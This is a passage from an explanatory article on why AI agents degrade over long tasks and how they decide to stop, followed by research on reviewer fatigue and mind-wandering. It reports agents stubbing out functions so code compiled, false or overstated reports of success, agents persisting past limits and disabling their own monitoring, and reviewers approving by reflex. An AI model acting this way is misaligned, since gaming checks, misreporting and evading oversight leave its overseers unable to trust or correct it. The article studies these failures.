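| Constant accuracy per step | 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% | 19% |

The measured slopes are gentler than those in the constant-accuracy row, even though Mittal found that constant accuracy per step best described 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. This is because the slopes pool all the models and the three instruction tasks. Some combinations hardly decline, and they keep the average up at 32 steps after the weaker ones have collapsed. A pooled slope is therefore a poor guide to how any particular agent declines.

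In the fourth task, the agent had to find its own way. It used a tool to inspect one item, learned from it where to look next, and followed this chain for a set number of links. Here are the success rates of five of the models:

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
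| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

A company that tested Qwen2.5-72B only on chains of two and four links would not have foreseen its results at 16. The figures are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on only 15 attempts. They are therefore imprecise, but the overall decline is too large to be chance.

Mittal also reports that accuracy per step dropped within long runs, from 58 per cent in the first third to 44 per cent in the last. Self-conditioning could explain the drop, but so could a simpler cause, errors carried over from earlier steps. If an agent gets an account balance wrong at step 5 and never corrects it, every later balance that builds on it is wrong too, even if the agent does the remaining sums perfectly. Mittal's figures may include such errors, unlike the scores in the running-total experiment.

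From an average accuracy of 61 per cent per step, Mittal projects a success rate of 42 per cent for tasks of 8 steps and 24 per cent for tasks of 100 steps. These projections can't be relied on, because 0.61⁸ is about 2 per cent, and over 100 steps the chance of success would be practically zero.

### When it helps to drop the history

Mittal concludes that agents decline because of the number of steps, not the length of the text. The padded regime gives some support to this, since spreading the work over many turns did not make the decline steeper. The compressed regime is harder to interpret because it removed information as well as shortening the text, so it cannot show how agents would perform with a shorter text that kept everything useful.

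A shorter history probably helped in one experiment and hurt in the other because the tasks differ in how much the model must carry forward. In the running-total task, the model needs only the last total. Several account balances are harder to carry forward. If the record of the current state omits a balance or gets one wrong, a model with the full history can recalculate it from the original instructions, but a model with a short window has to build on the mistake. The experiments also used different models and lengths, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

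In practical work, too, dropping the history helps when each step needs only the current state and hurts when later steps depend on earlier details. An agent converting a thousand photographs to another format can forget each one once it is finished. But if an agent building a website decides at step 3 how to store dates, it still needs that decision at step 40, when it writes the code that reads them. Most large projects include both kinds of step, so a fixed rule such as "keep the last ten turns" will sometimes delete details the agent still needs.

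### Long searches that end too early

Another form of context rot is giving up. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching through many documents. They tested four open models, released in late 2025 and 2026, that write out their reasoning. The tests used two sets of questions about the web and one about a fixed collection of documents. The context windows held about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens, and each agent could take up to 100 turns.

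Agents often stopped long before they filled their context windows. On the harder set of web questions, GLM-4.7 made 28 tool calls on average and answered 34 per cent correctly. In 58 per cent of its attempts, it either reported that it could not find the answer or gave a wrong answer with stated uncertainty. Such responses became much more common as the context grew, while wrong answers in short searches were more often confident.

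Hard questions lead to both long searches and failure, so this pattern alone does not prove that long contexts do harm. Xia and colleagues therefore gave the agents each question five times. Even on questions an agent usually got right, many of its failures came from giving up, so it was stopping early on questions it could solve. They also had another model label whether the agent was making progress at each step. Among searches of similar length, those with more fruitless steps were more likely to end in giving up. This suggests that the text's content matters as well as its length, as with the planted errors.

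Reminding the agents to carry on had almost no effect. With up to two reminders per search, GLM-4.7's rate of giving up on the hard web questions went from 58.2 to 57.8 per cent. Shortening the context worked much better. When the system replaced the history with a summary every time it reached 32,000 tokens, the rate fell to 1.4 per cent and accuracy rose from 34 to 49 per cent. However, the agent also made more than twice as many tool calls, and 42 per cent of its searches now ended without any answer, usually because it had used up its 100 turns. Some of the improvement must come from searching for longer, but the agent searched for longer because its context was shorter.

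Deleting old search results while keeping the agent's own reasoning also worked well. On the fixed collection of documents, it raised GLM-4.7's accuracy from 66 to 80 per cent, more than any summary did. This fits the distinction between useful and useless history, because an agent rarely needs to reread a page that lacked the answer but does need its notes on which candidates it has ruled out. For Qwen3.5, the stronger of the two models that Xia and colleagues compared in most detail, handing parts of the search to helper agents that returned only short reports worked best overall. GLM-4.7 did worse with helpers than with most other methods, so the best method depends on the model. The findings may not carry over to programming, which the researchers did not test.

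### What time horizons measure

Despite these weaknesses, agents can complete much longer tasks than they used to. The best-known measure of this comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the testers first find out how long each task takes human experts, then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

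The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can run. An agent with a two-hour horizon may take 20 minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours. In what METR calls a long task, later steps depend on what happened before, as when a programmer fixes one fault in a complex system and uncovers the next. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

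At the start of 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few long tasks to measure it well. METR later warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks, and in November it published an update with longer and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. According to press reports summarised by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

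Extending the horizon from five hours to a 40-hour week takes three doublings. If steps were independent and errors permanent, the error rate would have to fall to one eighth of its starting value. In practice, agents have probably also become better at noticing and repairing their mistakes, which lengthens the horizon too.

The exact numbers are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but plausible errors in the human times could put the horizons off by more than a factor of two in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily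 with length beyond 30 minutes. Human working time is therefore an uneven measure of how hard a task is for an agent.

A long horizon also doesn't mean that an agent is reliable. If its risk of failure were the same in every hour of work, an agent with a 50 per cent chance of finishing a 40-hour task would reach 80 per cent reliability only on tasks of up to about 13 hours, and 99 per cent only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes. Real failures are less evenly spread. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, when the model's horizon was a little over two hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a task's requirements can matter more than its length.

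AI models are weak at tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Programs and sums have an advantage because a computer can check them, both during training and while the model works.

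### How agents rewrote Bun in 11 days

The rewrite of Bun in May 2026 shows what agents can achieve when such checks are available. Bun is a widely used program for running and testing software written in JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its roughly 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler (the program that translates code into a form a computer can run) rejects many common memory errors. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that this would have taken three engineers about a year. Anthropic's Claude did it in 11 days for around $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but others can check the outcome. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices.

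The 11-day rewrite was split among many copies of Claude, and no single agent worked on it throughout. At the busiest times, about 64 copies worked in parallel, each on a small piece such as one file or one group of errors. The original had 1,448 files, and an agent translating one of them did not need the history of all the others. Much of the rewrite was therefore closer to METR's thousand separate problems than to one enormous task.

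The pieces still had to fit together, so Sumner put the shared decisions in writing first. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. The guide was specific enough to ban particular software libraries, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* A second document recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner then tried the procedure on three files before starting on the rest.

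After that, the work went through several checks. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change, seeing only the change and not the reasoning behind it, with instructions to find faults. In one case they caught code that the compiler had accepted but that would have released the same memory twice. The compiler produced a list of about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. Finally, Bun's existing tests checked in more than a million places that the program did what it should. The tests were written in another language, so they worked for both versions. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had dropped from 972 to 23.

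Sumner also monitored the process for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he usually had Claude change the instructions that produced the faulty code, so that the fault would not recur in hundreds of other places. About two minutes into the main translation, agents began interfering with one another's unfinished work, so he banned the commands that caused it. Later, when he asked for all the code to compile, agents replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, which compiled but didn't do what the functions were supposed to do. Someone had to notice this and tell the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

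Even so, checks lower the error rate only for the kinds of mistakes they can detect. The team later found and fixed 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced. One came from an instruction that looks almost identical in both languages. In Rust, the finished program skips this instruction but the version developers use for testing runs it, so the fault stayed hidden during development.

The rewrite does not contradict the experiments on decline, because its agents had short tasks, written rules, quick feedback and a person who could change the process. The rewrite is not evidence that one agent could work alone for 11 days on something no program can test, such as choosing which research question to pursue.

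### How this differs from human fatigue

On a graph, an agent's decline can look like a tired person's, with good work at the start and more errors later. The resemblance is partly real. The chance of making at least one mistake grows with the number of steps for people too, so a bookkeeper who gets 99 per cent of entries right has the same 37 per cent chance of making 100 entries without a mistake. An agent that stops searching after many failures also resembles a person who gets discouraged.

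Accuracy on individual steps changes for different reasons. Sinha and colleagues point out that people often get better at a repetitive task with practice. Fatigue may then undo some of that gain, though experiments differ on how much accuracy people lose. Rest can restore a tired person's performance, and a reward can make them try harder.

An agent's accuracy depends on the text it receives. The clearest evidence is that the planted errors made models less accurate, even though the models had not made those mistakes or done any of the earlier work. A person who reads a colleague's error-filled notes may be misled by them, but doesn't become as tired as the colleague who spent all day writing them. An agent that has done a thousand steps can work as well as it did at the start, without any rest, if the text it receives next is short and accurate.

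Hours of effort are a reasonable warning sign of decline in people, but running time is a weak one for an agent. Designers would do better to watch how many steps depend on one another, how many uncorrected errors and failed attempts remain in the agent's context, and how many of its mistakes a check would catch.

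## How agents decide when to stop

An agent's run ends when the model stops requesting tools or when the surrounding program cuts it off. No growing fatigue pushes the model to stop, so its designers need some idea of when it should stop.

### When another attempt isn't worth it

Suppose an agent is trying to repair a faulty program. There is a 0.8 chance that the agent can repair it at all. If it can, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3. A repair is worth 100 points, and each attempt subtracts 5.

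The first attempt has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 24 points, well above its cost. Each failure then makes it more likely that the task is beyond the agent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the task is solvable after n failures:

p(n) = (0.8 × 0.7ⁿ) / (0.8 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.2)

The numerator is the chance that the task is solvable and the agent has still failed n times. The 0.2 is the chance that the task is unsolvable, in which case the agent always fails. Another attempt is worthwhile if p(n) × 0.3 × 100 is more than 5, so p(n) has to be above one sixth.

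| Failures so far | Chance that the task is solvable | Expected value of the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 24.0 |
| 3 | 58% | 17.4 |
| 6 | 32% | 9.6 |
| 8 | 19% | 5.6 |
| 9 | 14% | 4.2 |

The agent should therefore stop after nine failures. Looking further ahead doesn't change the answer, because every later attempt would be worth even less. An agent that follows this rule solves 77 per cent of such tasks. Even though this rule is optimal, about one in seven of the tasks the agent abandons was solvable.

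Now suppose each attempt takes more points than the last, as it does for someone who is getting tired. If the increase is one point per attempt, the sixth takes 10 points and is worth 12.1, but the seventh takes 11 and is worth only 9.6, so the person should stop after six failures. For an agent that uses a constant 1 point per attempt, it makes sense to go on until the fourteenth failure. This is the opportunity-cost rule again, except that continuing loses value because each failure is evidence that the next attempt will fail too.

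When each attempt takes more effort than the last, even stubborn people eventually stop. Suppose someone still believes after every failure that the next attempt has a 0.8 chance of success, and so values it at 24 points. If the effort of an attempt starts at 5 points and rises by one after each failure, they stop after 19 failures. If it stays at 5, they never stop. Likewise, an AI agent that misreads its own progress won't stop unless someone sets a limit.

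### Budgets

The simplest limit is a fixed number of steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives 50 per task as an example. A fixed limit always works as a backstop, but it doesn't adjust to how the task is going. In the repair example, a limit of nine attempts yields a net average of 55 points per task. A limit of three yields 41, because the agent abandons too many solvable tasks, and a limit of 30 yields 37, because the agent makes too many attempts at unsolvable ones.

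Time limits have the same weakness, because they stop agents that are slowly making progress as well as agents that are stuck. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 46 long computer tasks, such as reproducing an experiment or repairing a data-processing program, usually with 90 minutes for each. Of the 660 unresolved runs they classified, 79 per cent ended because time ran out while the agent was still working. Most of these agents were far from finishing. On a scale from 0 to 1 that includes partial credit, the timed-out runs averaged between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model.

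Designers can also show the agent its budget. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a tracker that adds a note to every round with the number of tool calls used and the number left. This is meant to help the model adjust its strategy without extra training. To do that well, the model also has to estimate how much work remains.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, can make that estimate. The tasks were solving box-pushing puzzles, answering questions that required searching, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse. The researchers first recorded complete runs, then showed the model each run up to a given turn and asked it either to give a range for the budget it still needed or to declare the task impossible.

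The models' predictions were too optimistic. In runs that ended in failure, they still judged the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. In all 20 combinations of model and task, they underestimated how much more of the budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at predicting whether they would succeed (r ≈ 0.35).

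Even a late warning has some value. Ending each run at the first "impossible" judgment would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant offered the largest saving but also raised the most false alarms. As in the repair example, whether stopping early is worthwhile depends on how much a success is worth and how much an attempt costs. The models made these judgments because researchers asked for them at every turn. An agent in ordinary use may never consider the question unless its designers build it in.

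A larger budget doesn't reliably improve an agent's work either. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes a large comparison of agents in which higher settings for reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs. Another study in the review tested ten leading agents and found no reliable gain from longer reasoning or more attempts, partly because the agents often couldn't tell which of their attempts had succeeded.

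### Loops

The stopping rule counts failed attempts, but an agent that runs the same failing command nine times has made only one distinct attempt. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a tool call repeated with the same arguments and the same result, so that the step adds no information.

Agents often get stuck in loops. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that when Gemini-3-Flash planned one step at a time, it repeated an identical call in 30 to 45 per cent of tasks on two sets of questions, often straight after the call had failed or returned nothing. When it planned all its calls in advance, it did so in 2 to 6 per cent. Albayaydh and colleagues also cite a study of long programming sessions in which agents increasingly reread files they had already processed and repeated failed calls.

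A model can be very good at single steps and still repeat itself over a whole task. In *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), a model called Jev picked the right tool in all 200 tests that required a single choice. But when it failed at whole tasks on three benchmarks, 48, 77 and 88 per cent of its steps were repeats. A step counted as a repeat only from its third occurrence.

Chen and colleagues found that, averaged over six models, looping runs failed 59.5 per cent of the time, compared with 33.4 per cent for other runs. Hard tasks probably account for part of this gap. A separate experiment gives firmer evidence about what causes loops. The researchers took 300 working histories from Qwen3-8B, a small model, and prepared two versions of each, one with the record of the latest tool call and one without it. The model repeated that call in 3.3 per cent of samples when the record was included and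 in 48.8 per cent when it was removed.

Compaction removes such records. When Qwen3-8B worked from summaries instead of its full history, the share of runs with loops rose from 29 to 57 per cent. But lost records can't explain all of the looping, because in a quarter of the runs with summaries, the model repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in its context.

A program can easily detect exact repeats. The method in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* compares each call and its arguments with the most recent ones, but this also flags an agent that sensibly checks every few minutes whether a download has finished. Chen and colleagues describe how OpenHands, a platform for programming agents, avoids this by requiring the same action and the same result four times in a row. That rule misses an agent that alternates between two useless actions. The system in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool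 Calling* (2026) also looks for stretches of similar behaviour and prompts the agent to try something different. A looser detector catches more loops but also interrupts more useful work. Successful runs contain repeats too, so *Stop Going in Circles* treats repetition as a sign that the agent may need help, not as proof of failure.

The textbook also suggests stepping in when the agent's state has not changed for several steps. This catches a stalled agent but misses one that keeps making and undoing the same edit, because its files keep changing. It could also flag an agent that is making good progress through a long manual without changing anything. A better check would measure completed parts of the task, as Li and colleagues did, but someone has to define those parts in advance.

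In tests by Chen and colleagues, training a model to avoid loops worked better than blocking them. Their blocker refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result. In 71 per cent of tasks, Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made, about as often as without the blocker, and its success rate stayed at 25 per cent. For the training, the researchers paired each looping action with the first different, non-looping action from later in the same run, and trained the model to prefer the second. The share of runs with loops fell from 57 to 6 per cent, and the average number of steps fell from 15 to fewer than 5. The success rate hardly changed, so for this model loops mostly wasted effort and were not the main reason for failure. The success rate of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rose from 38 to 45 per cent.

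### Stopping too early

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, agents ended 124 unsuccessful runs on their own before time ran out. In 14 of these, they had earned at least 0.75 of the available credit. Seven different models stopped this close to finishing on the same legal task, each with about 20 minutes left, which suggests that the task contained a requirement that was easy to overlook. The tests were hidden, so the agents would have had to look for faults without any visible sign of them. Other runs ended much further from completion. Kimi K2.6 had earned only 0.11 of the credit on average when it stopped on its own.

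*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model that was supposed to carry out a whole research project wrote down a hypothesis, announced that it was ready for the next instruction and ended its run after about 65 seconds. That would be a natural place to stop in a conversation, but nobody was waiting to reply to this model.

Agents also report success when they have failed. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests models that control robots by writing programs, 15 to 34 per cent of failed attempts ended with a claim of success, depending on the setup. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) examined ten models on tasks in which an agent moves around and handles objects. When agents reached the goal and reported it correctly, they did so within about two steps of reaching it. But 65 to 88 per cent of their false reports of success came when they had made no measurable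 progress, so most of these reports were not caused by overlooking a final detail.

False reports by coding agents are often partly true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69 per cent of the unfaithful claims it collected overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. But it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the person who asked for it never received it.

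Some models give up because they misjudge how much room they have left. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) call this context anxiety in *Lost in Context*, though they measured what models wrote, not what they felt. Six models tried 270 versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time. The hardest version takes 4,095 moves, which still fits within the models' limits. Other models then searched the six models' reasoning for statements that the task was too long to complete.

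Such statements accompanied 73 per cent of the failures of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66 per cent of those of DeepSeek R1, but only 11 per cent of those of the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5 per cent of those of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models overestimated the tokens they needed by about 24 per cent in runs with these statements and underestimated them by 19 per cent in the others. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that overestimates lead models to give up. But they asked for the estimates after each run, so a model that had already called the task too long may have given a number to match. Training on correct solutions without such statements cut the frequency of the statements by more than half, which suggests that the models could do more than they attempted.

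Newer models show a related habit when they manage their own context. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026), models could choose when to compact their history. When told to consider this only after using 85 per cent of the available space, most waited until about then. Without the instruction, Claude Opus typically first compacted at 16 per cent, Kimi at 29 and DeepSeek at 40. Early compaction can save tokens, but it discards details that the agent still has room to keep.

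These errors are a good reason not to let the agent decide alone whether it has finished. *Bounded Loops* (2026) argues that the decision should depend on a check that the working agent cannot alter, as with the compiler and tests in the rewrite of Bun. Designers then need to know how often that check accepts unfinished work.

### Training to finish, and permission to quit

Training can push an agent towards carrying on. Suppose a model earns 1 point for solving a task and nothing for failing or for admitting that it cannot solve it. It then never gains by quitting, because even a tiny chance of success is worth more than zero. If the grader accepts some false reports, the model can expect to score even higher by claiming success. A reward of 0.1 points for an honest admission would make quitting the better choice once the chance of success fell below 10 per cent.

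It is difficult to reward a model for quitting only when it should. Lin and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers, to train a small model to judge whether it could finish a task. The model either called every task impossible or produced answers in an invalid format. Training it on worked examples first avoided this, and on the box-pushing puzzles the examples alone raised its accuracy from about 25 to 90 per cent. What models learned about budgets on one kind of task carried over poorly to another.

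Persistence also has risks beyond wasted computing. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that a long-running model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company paused internal access to the model, then restored limited access after adding safeguards. In October, OpenAI described agents that had continued their tasks past proper limits. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

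In September 2026, Anthropic also described models that had kept working on tasks past proper limits. It attributed this to recklessness, which it defines as a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm, and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. Anthropic looked for the source of the biased reasoning in its training and found no single root cause. Biased reasoning is a particular problem for stopping rules that rely on the agent's own judgment, because the agent may explain away the evidence that should make it stop.

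*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found that agents with explicit permission to quit behaved much more safely in risky or ambiguous situations and were only slightly less helpful. The option also has to work. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an agent that announced it was giving up, called the tool for doing so, and then did the same on its next turn. Anthropic likewise reports that its models tried to stop the task in some of the incidents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that an agent explain what it achieved and why it stopped, and save its work so that someone can resume it.

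### The supervisor still gets tired

People pause work because they need rest, but these pauses also create chances to review the work. A programmer who goes home at six has to leave the code in a state that will make sense the next morning, and may notice a mistake on rereading it. A nurse whose shift ends has to explain each patient's condition to a colleague, who can ask questions. An agent that works through the night has no such pauses unless its designers add them, and the person who checks its work still gets tired.

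Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents. They made 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 28 to 42 per cent, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. Approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell during the same period, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient.

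Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had grown used to the agents and were reading less carefully. But they did not measure code quality, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may reflect a growing backlog. Because the study compares reviews over weeks and months, it does not show how attention changes within a working day or whether a break restores it.

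A heavy load of approval requests could plausibly make matters worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated requests wear down scrutiny until people approve by reflex. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer with limited attention and concludes that asking for approval more often can make a system less safe. If a reviewer has one hour of careful attention a day, five requests get 12 minutes each, but 500 get about seven seconds each, however important they are. This result comes from modelling, not from an experiment with reviewers.

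*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving reviewers between tasks, as do Yu and colleagues. It also suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. Designers can also make agents wait, since waiting does not tire them. An agent that reaches an important decision at three in the morning can save its work and wait until the supervisor has slept, and the only drawback is the delay.

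## What mind-wandering costs and whether it aids creativity

A person checking an agent's work may be wide awake and still miss a fault, because people's thoughts stray during almost any task that lasts more than a few minutes. Psychologists measure this with thought probes, interrupting people at unpredictable moments to ask what they were just thinking about. The rate of mind-wandering is the share of answers that report thoughts unrelated to the task.

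### How often thoughts stray

*Mind-wandering increases in frequency over time during task performance* (2025), a meta-analysis led by Anthony Zanesco, pools almost half a million such answers from more than 10,000 people in 68 research reports. The longer people worked, the more often their thoughts strayed. Towards the end, they were off task at least half the time, according to Neuroscience News' *Mind Wandering is Inevitable Over Time*.

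How quickly people drift off task varies a good deal between studies. Among 260 people listening to a lecture, about 31 per cent were off task at the start, and the odds of being off task rose by 1.7 per cent a minute. At that rate, half would be off task after 46 minutes. Among 57 people looking at pictures, about 20 per cent were off task at the start, and the figure hardly rose.

Zanesco's team was surprised to find no systematic difference in mind-wandering between hard and easy tasks. But studies of hard tasks also differ from studies of easy ones in many other ways. Experiments that change only the difficulty find that people's minds wander much more during the easy version, and creativity research relies on this difference.

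Zanesco suggests that lecturers cover the most important material early. Someone reviewing a long piece of work could likewise start with the part where a mistake would do the most harm.

### What people miss

The link between mind-wandering and performance is best understood for reading. Across 73 correlations from 25 papers, with 3,926 participants, people whose minds wandered more tended to understand less of the text (r = −0.21). Differences in mind-wandering account for about 4 per cent of the differences in comprehension. The correlation is equivalent to a gap of about 0.43 standard deviations between two groups of equal size, which counts as a small effect. Studies that used thought probes found a slightly stronger correlation of −0.23, with a confidence interval from −0.26 to −0.19.

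The figures for learning in general are similar. *Task-unrelated thought during educational activities* (2022), another meta-analysis, found that students were off task about 30 per cent of the time and that the average correlation with learning was −0.27. The two analyses probably share some studies, so they are not independent evidence. For other laboratory tasks, such as searching a display for a target, the average correlation is about −0.24.

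One explanation for the link is that small gaps in comprehension lead to larger ones. A reader whose attention has turned inward still moves their eyes along the line but takes in fewer of the words. They then cannot work out what the sentence claims, so they cannot fit the next one into their understanding of the whole text. Someone who drifts off for a few lines of a contract may miss that a deadline applies to only one party, and then misread every later clause that mentions it.

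Poor comprehension may also cause mind-wandering. A reader who doesn't know half the words, or can no longer follow the argument, has little reason to keep trying. Boredom and a limited working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) could produce both mind-wandering and low comprehension scores. The correlation therefore can't show how much better people would do if their thoughts never strayed.

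Some evidence links poorer performance more closely to mind-wandering at the time. *Mind wandering simultaneously prolongs reactions and promotes creative incubation* (Leszczynski, Chaieb and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments that linked mind-wandering to slower reactions in a monotonous task. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues, 2025) describes a large study of military personnel who did a similar task for 20 minutes and performed worse as their minds wandered more. This doesn't show whether the mind-wandering or the decline in performance came first, but it makes fixed differences between people, such as intelligence, a less likely explanation.

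### The experiment behind the creativity claim

Many psychologists weigh these costs against one large benefit, which is that people come up with better ideas when their minds wander. Most of the experimental support comes from *Inspired by Distraction* (Baird, Smallwood and colleagues, 2012), which used a standard test of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas. Participants get two minutes to list as many unusual uses as they can for an everyday object, such as a brick.

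The 145 participants first did this for two objects. The researchers then divided them into four groups of about 36. Three groups took a 12-minute break, and the fourth continued without one.

During the break, one group did an easy 0-back task, which requires no memory of earlier digits. Digits appeared one at a time, and participants judged whether each coloured digit was odd or even. A second group did a 1-back task. When a coloured question mark appeared, they judged whether the digit before it was odd or even, so they had to pay attention to every digit. The third group sat quietly.

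Everyone then listed uses for four objects, the original two and two new ones. An answer earned a point if it appeared no more than twice in the whole sample. For the original objects, the group that did the easy task improved more than each of the other three. Those three groups did not differ reliably from one another, so neither resting nor doing the harder task helped.

The new objects tested another possible explanation, that the easy task had simply put people in a better state for thinking. That should have helped them with any object, but they showed no advantage on the new ones. The easy-task group also did not report thinking about the unusual uses more than the others did during the break, which counts against the idea that they had kept working on the problem.

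Baird and colleagues concluded that mind-wandering was the likely cause, because the group with the easy task reported more of it than the group with the harder task (an average of 2.47 versus 2.15 on a scale from 1 to 5). They suggested that during mind-wandering, unconscious activity may spread from one idea to others associated with it, so that a person who returns to the brick can more easily think of distantly related ideas.

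The resting group does not fit this explanation well. Its mind-wandering score was 2.35, between those of the other two groups and not reliably different from either, yet its ideas improved no more than those of people who had no break. Baird and colleagues reply that the score is hard to interpret, since people sitting quietly have no task for their thoughts to wander from. That is reasonable, but it means the experiment found a benefit from one easy task without isolating mind-wandering as the reason.

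The results were also volatile because the researchers calculated each person's improvement as a percentage of their first score. Going from one rare answer to two counted as a 100 per cent improvement, while going from ten to eleven counted as 10 per cent. In groups of 36, a few people with low first scores can change the average a lot.

### Attempts to repeat it

Smeekens and Kane (2016), in *Working memory capacity, mind wandering, and creative cognition*, ran three studies with breaks between or within tests of divergent thinking. They measured mind-wandering with thought probes during the break rather than by asking people about it afterwards. They also told participants to be creative and scored the answers in several ways. People whose minds wandered more during the break did not produce more creative answers afterwards.

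Five years later, Steindorf, Hammerton and Rummel (2021), in *Mind Wandering Outside the Box*, also tested people's creativity before and after a 12-minute 0-back task, asking for ideas based on figures as well as words. They too found no reliable link between mind-wandering and later creativity. They also examined whether the probes affected the results, since asking people about their thoughts could interrupt their mind-wandering.

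Baird had tested whether a task that makes people wander more helps them, but these two teams tested whether people who wander more do better. Neither team compared an easy break task with a hard one to see whether the ideas differed. Murray, Liang and colleagues therefore went back to comparing tasks in *What are the benefits of mind wandering to creativity?*, with 443 people in two online studies.

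The researchers used a 2-back as the hard task, which is more difficult than Baird's 1-back. About once a minute, participants were prompted to report whether they had been thinking about the digits, the upcoming creativity test or something else, so that the researchers could separate mind-wandering from preparation for the test. Three raters who did not know which task each person had done scored each idea from 1 (very obvious) to 5 (very imaginative).

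In the first study, 186 people did one of the digit tasks and then listed uses for a brick. This was a weak test of incubation, because they had not tried the problem before the break and so had no problem to set aside. In the second study, 257 people listed uses for a marble or a balloon, spent 12 minutes on a digit task, and then tried both the same object and the other one. These are the results, with the ratings in the second study referring to the repeated object:

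| Study and break task | Probes that found people off task | Average rating of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| First study, easy task | 39% | 2.53 |
| First study, hard task | 18% | 2.48 |
| Second study, easy task | 44% | 2.48 |
| Second study, hard task | 13% | 2.51 |

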